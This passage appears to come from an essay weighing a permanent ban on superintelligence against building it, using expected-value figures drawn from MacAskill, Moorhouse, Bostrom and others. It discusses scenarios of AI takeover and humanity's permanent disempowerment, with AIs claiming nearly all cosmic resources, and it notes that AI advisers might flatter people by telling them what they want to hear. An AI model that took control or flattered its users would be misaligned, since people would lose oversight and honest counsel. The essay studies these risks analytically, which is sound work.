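Setting *f*(SI) at 1 is generous to superintelligence. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that even if it does, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He and Moorhouse define the "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

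If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survival would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, the expected value is 8% of that best future. A ban that eliminated the 20% risk of catastrophe would gain nothing if it also reduced the value of survival from 10% to 8%. MacAskill notes that raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk.

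The same figures can make a permanent ban look better. If *p*(SI) is 80% and *f*(SI) is 10%, a ban with a 30% chance of reaching the endowment is better as long as *f*(ban) is above about 27%, which means a civilization without superintelligence would have to use the endowment almost three times as well as one with it. If both would waste nine-tenths of the value for the same reasons, the waste doesn't affect the comparison, and the ban is better only when *p*(SI) is below 30%, as before.

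Moorhouse and MacAskill expect waste because many things have to go right together. *No easy eutopia* defines a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. They suggest that value behaves like a product of several factors, so a serious failure in any one of them destroys most of the value. If six factors are each at 90%, the product is 53%, just enough to count as mostly-great. If one of the six falls to 10%, the product is 6%.

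A ban would affect only some of these factors. The first is who gets the resources of space. With superintelligence, the settlement of other star systems could begin within decades, and Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that whoever moved first would claim nearly everything that would ever be available. Dividing space equally could also go badly if many owners had no use for their share or used it to do harm. A ban would give people centuries to agree on a better system before any ship left, though they might not use the time well.

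The treatment of digital minds could go wrong with or without superintelligence. People might own them like software and give little thought to their welfare. Or digital minds might get the vote, multiply until they were the great majority, and replace human values with their own. Bans (a) and (b) would slow either outcome but not prevent it. Ban (c) would prevent both, but it would also prevent all the digital lives that might have gone well.

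The hardest factor to judge is whether people would aim at the right things. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", minds in constant bliss without friendship, knowledge or freedom. That could be nearly the best possible use of a galaxy if well-being consists only of pleasant experience, but an almost total waste if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. A superintelligence might help people think through this question, but people could also train their AI advisers, deliberately or not, to tell them what they wanted to hear. Under a ban, people would have to answer the question on their own, but they could take as long as they liked.

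### If humans keep only a sliver

A superintelligence might spare humanity but leave it little of the universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of current AI development. Systems that learn from human writing could have at least a little goodwill toward people, and looking after humanity would take almost none of their resources. People would then live comfortably on a tiny share of matter while AIs took nearly everything else.

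One commenter on the essay thinks this outcome requires AIs to care about people within a narrow range. AIs that cared slightly less would put humanity's share to some other use, and people would eventually die out, while AIs that cared slightly more would share real power. Another commenter cites Yudkowsky's comparison with billionaires. Earth's sunlight might be no larger a share of a superintelligence's resources than a few dollars are of a billionaire's, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them.

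If humans kept one star out of the 2 × 10²⁰ that Bostrom considered reachable, and only their share counted, *f*(SI) would be 5 × 10⁻²¹. They could run about 5 × 10³⁷ digital lives there. Habitats across all the reachable galaxies could support 200,000 times as many biological lives. Even ban (c) would therefore be better than certain disempowerment if it had a reasonable chance of getting people to those galaxies.

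A more realistic comparison treats disempowerment as one possible result of building superintelligence. Suppose people have a 90% chance of surviving it and, if they survive, a one-in-three chance of keeping control of most of the endowment. Their overall chance of keeping control of most of the endowment is then 30%. A permanent ban breaks even at exactly 30% in the most favorable case above, with digital minds and fast ships. Anyone who wants humanity to have the galaxies will therefore find superintelligence too attractive if they consider only the risk of extinction.

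Someone who cares equally about all minds may judge the same outcome differently. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI that took over might settle the stars and create an immense number of AI workers, whose welfare would matter if they were conscious. If those workers had good lives, the future could be worth a great deal even though humans had lost nearly all of it, and *f*(SI) might be high. If they suffered, *f*(SI) could be negative, and a permanent ban would be better even if it kept people at home. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts nonhuman minds as part of humanity's future only if humanity would welcome them as a good part of it after properly understanding them.
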